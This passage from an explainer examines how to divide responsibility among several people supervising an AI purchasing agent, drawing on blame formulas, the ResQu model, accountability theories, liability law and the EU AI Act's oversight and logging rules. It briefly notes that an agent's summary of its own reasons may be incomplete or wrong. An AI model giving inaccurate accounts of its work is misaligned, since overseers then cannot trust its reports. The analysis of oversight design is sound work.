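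If the security officer were 90% sure that a colleague would stop a false payment, her degree of blame would fall to 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. Under this formula, the usual excuse for social loafing, that someone else would check, reduces her blame. A critic could reply that she should have known her colleagues never see the log. Chockler and Halpern allow for this by also calculating blame from what a person ought to have believed, but then people have to agree on what that was.

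### An information-based measure

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure how much a person contributes beyond what the machine has already determined. In its simplest form, the measure is

*H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*).

*Z* is the final decision and *Y* is the machine's recommendation. *H*(*Z*) is the *entropy* of the decision, or how uncertain it is, and *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the recommendation. The result is 0 if the person always follows the machine, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if the recommendation makes no difference to the decision.

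Suppose the purchasing agent recommends half of all orders, and a lone supervisor follows its advice 90% of the time, whether the advice is for or against an order. The supervisor's responsibility is about 0.47. If the supervisor follows the advice 99% of the time, the figure drops to 0.08. So a company can name someone as the final decision-maker while that person decides almost nothing. A high figure isn't necessarily good, though, because a supervisor who overrules the agent at random scores as high as one who overrules it equally often for good reasons.

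In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer tested the model in two laboratory experiments. The model's predictions correlated strongly with how much people contributed and how responsible they felt. The main exception was people who were much worse at the task than the machine. They relied on it too little and so took on more responsibility than they should have.

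The model compares a human with a machine, and it's unclear how to divide the human part among several people. Scoring each supervisor by what their vote adds for someone who already knows everything else can give a total that is too low or too high. If the project lead and the budget holder always vote alike, either vote reveals the other, so each scores 0 even if together they decide everything. If they vote independently, each approves half of the orders and an order needs both approvals, each scores about 0.62, for a total above 1.

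Douer and Meyer also assume that people and machines behave the same way over time. Their model leaves out timing, so it can't distinguish a warning that arrives before a payment from one that arrives an hour later. Its result is an average over many decisions, which makes it more useful for comparing designs than for finding out who caused a particular theft.

### Matching accountability with control

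Grote, Parker and Crowston (2026), in *Taming artificial intelligence*, argue that people should be accountable only for what they can control. A person has control, in this sense, if they can influence a system, understand what it is doing and predict what it will do next. The paper takes its definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens, for whom an accountable person has to explain their conduct to a *forum*, such as an employer or a court, which can question and judge them, and may face consequences. Accountability gives people who have control a reason to use it to prevent harm.

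Joint supervision can fail when someone is accountable for a result they can't control. The security officer at the purchasing company, for example, is accountable for fraud but can't stop a payment. It can also fail when someone has control but no accountability, like a manager who can change the approval rule without answering for the result. Both problems can arise when people in control pass their accountability on to people who have no control.

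Grote and colleagues would move accountability away from an AI system's users as the system becomes harder to understand. Users who can understand and correct the system should answer for the results. If it is too complex for them, its developers should answer, because they can still freeze it or restrict what it does. If even the developers have little control because senior managers want to push the technology to its limits, those managers should answer.

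The paper proposes a theory without testing it, though it cites some relevant experiments and surveys. Accountability causes less stress for people who have more say over their own work, and it reduces biases in people's decisions only if they understand those biases. So telling supervisors that they will be held responsible for trusting the agent too much is unlikely to be enough to prevent this.

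Grote and colleagues want developers, users and managers to negotiate who controls what and who is responsible for it, and to revisit this as the system changes. They recognise that some of these people have much more power than others, but hope they will see the benefits of cooperating. This seems optimistic, given that Uber's test drivers had little power to negotiate for a second person in the car.

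### Answering without being at fault

If people answer only for what they control, nobody may have to answer for an AI agent that no one fully controls. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, by Baum, Kiener, Langer and Laux, avoids this problem by separating answerability from blame. It considers a single principal who sets an agent's goals and limits in advance, inspects what the agent did and revises the rules. This person has *strict moral answerability* for any harm their role required them to guard against, meaning they owe an explanation even if they did nothing wrong and could not have foreseen the particular event.

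The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for harm they had an opportunity to avoid. Kiener replies that people can owe an explanation if they had an opportunity to take precautions, even if they had none to prevent the particular harm. For example, a principal may have had no chance to stop a particular payment, but could have taken precautions against fraud when writing the agent's rules.

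In explaining the decision, the principal may justify it by showing that nothing was wrong with it, or may admit a mistake but offer a good excuse. The question of blame arises only if neither works. People the agent harmed can demand an answer even if nobody can reconstruct why it acted as it did.

If the agent ignored a clear rule because its software was defective, the provider is also answerable, but this does not reduce what the principal owes. In the paper's phrase, responsibility is "not a pie", so each of them can be fully answerable for the same harm. The degrees of responsibility that add up to 3 work similarly.

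Baum and colleagues leave out arrangements with several principals because their analysis of responsibility "resists straightforward extension" to them. The difficulty would arise in the purchasing company if the project lead wrote the rules about parts, the budget holder wrote the spending limits and the security officer listed the barred suppliers. Each set of rules would be adequate for its author's role, but none would cover a change of bank account by email.

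If each supervisor is responsible only for their own rules, nobody is responsible for a missing rule. Making all three responsible for everything would require each to explain rules they could not change, which is the mismatch Grote and colleagues warn about. The company could make one person responsible for finding missing rules, with the power to add a rule or suspend the agent until someone adds one. That would probably settle who has to explain a missing rule, but not how to hold three people responsible for a decision they made together.

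### One name or several

Naming one person as responsible is practical because everyone knows whom to call, nobody waits for a colleague to act, and the named person can't blame someone else after a failure.

The danger is that the company names somebody and does nothing more. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that a person shouldn't be responsible for supervising a system that its makers did not design for supervision. They want the builders and deployers of AI agents to share the responsibility. Builders should make an agent's work possible to inspect and correct, and deployers should give supervisors enough time, training and authority.

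Passi and Singh still want organisations to specify who may halt an agent, revoke its access, demand a rerun, inspect its records or contest its output. This is closer to naming a person for each power than to making everyone responsible for everything. Their argument draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, which shows why supervision is hard but doesn't test whether sharing responsibility reduces failures.

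Some philosophers think the organisation itself can also be responsible. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a company or state can have goals and act on them, so it can deserve blame. In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox uses the example of Britain's infected blood scandal, in which the National Health Service gave contaminated products to thousands of patients. Many individuals made mistakes, but each may bear only a small part of the blame, while the state bears full blame.

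Not every set of people is a group agent. Storrs-Fox gives the example of a company's left-handed employees, who have no goals as a group. The three supervisors may not be a group agent either if they never meet and only carry out separate checks, and the company would then be the better candidate. Storrs-Fox also argues that a group of humans and AI agents is culpable for an action only if humans play an appropriate role in causing it. A company that lets its AI agent buy things with hardly any human involvement might therefore escape moral blame, which he takes as a reason to structure such groups carefully.

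A company can usually pay more compensation than an employee can, which is a reason to hold it responsible. But if only the company ever pays, a manager who removes a second supervisor to save money has little personal reason to be careful. It seems better to hold both the company and the individuals responsible.

Courts sometimes cannot tell which of several possible culprits caused the harm. Chiodo and colleagues suggest learning from British cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after exposure to asbestos at several companies. In 2006, the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused. Within months, Parliament changed this for mesothelioma so that a victim could claim the full amount from any one responsible employer, which could then seek contributions from the others. That protects victims better when some employers have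 gone bankrupt. Applying either rule to AI supervision would be a considerable step, but the choice would be much the same if a company and its AI provider had both contributed to a loss.

### What Article 26(2) requires

Article 26(2) of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems ("deployers") to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Like the two-person rule in Article 14(5), it applies from December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III. The list covers hiring software but not ordinary purchasing, so the company in our example would probably be following the rule voluntarily.

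Of the qualities required of an overseer, authority is the hardest to satisfy under joint supervision. A security officer who can only send warnings would be a poor choice as the sole overseer for fraud, however well trained she is. It is unclear whether each of several overseers needs all of these qualities, or all of the abilities listed in Article 14. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so they can choose one overseer or several.

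The organisation must assign suitable people and can be fined if it doesn't. The article does not make the assigned person liable for whatever goes wrong, or settle who must compensate a victim. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* also separates the deployer's duty to assign a competent overseer from the overseer's own duties, so appointing someone doesn't transfer all responsibility to them.

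### What role charts and logs can prove

A *role chart* lists who is supposed to do what. A dated chart signed by the supervisors can show that the company assigned them a task and that they knew about it, but not that they had time for it or that their controls worked. In Tempe, Uber had assigned someone to watch the road, but she was looking away shortly before the crash. The purchasing company can at least compare its chart with the permissions in its software. The chart is wrong if it lists the security officer as able to suspend the agent but her account lacks that permission.

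Logs are better evidence of what happened. Article 26(6) generally requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. A log can show which account approved a payment, when, and what information was on the screen. This can clear people as well as incriminate them. If the payment screen never displayed the new bank account, the budget holder has a good excuse for missing it.

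Attention is much harder to prove. Someone who approves a long contract after three seconds has almost certainly not read it, but taking five minutes doesn't prove that they did. A record of two approvals doesn't show that the second person checked independently, as the study of nurses' double checks made clear. Even the evidence in Tempe left room for dispute. Records showed that a video was playing on the driver's phone, and a camera showed her looking down, but she told investigators she had been looking at the software's display.

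A complete log may also be too long to understand. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating AI agents had to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents and exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. An agent's summary of its own reasons is not a reliable shortcut, because it may be incomplete or wrong.

Checking only the result can be worse. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, an agent asked to calculate the average speed of a group of fruit flies used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, the answer was close enough to pass, and the researchers discovered the mistake only when they examined the steps. Similarly, if the purchasing agent skips checking a supplier's bank account and the account happens to be genuine, the payment will still look correct.

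When several people supervise an AI system, it can be difficult to tell whose input mattered. Chiodo and colleagues describe a trade-off they consider unavoidable. If a person only accepts or rejects the system's final result, that person's role is clear, but how the system reached the result is much less clear. If people and the system exchange many questions and answers, the record shows more of the process, but it is harder to tell which contribution caused a failure.

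The company can sometimes reduce this problem by running the agent again in a test environment without one supervisor's message. If the agent no longer pays the thief, that message probably mattered. Chockler and Halpern's measure is based on the same reasoning about what would have happened if someone had chosen differently. But a language model may act differently each time, so the company would have to run the test repeatedly, both with and without the message. It would also need the exact version of the model, all the instructions and the replies from suppliers' websites, which an ordinary log of approvals doesn't contain.
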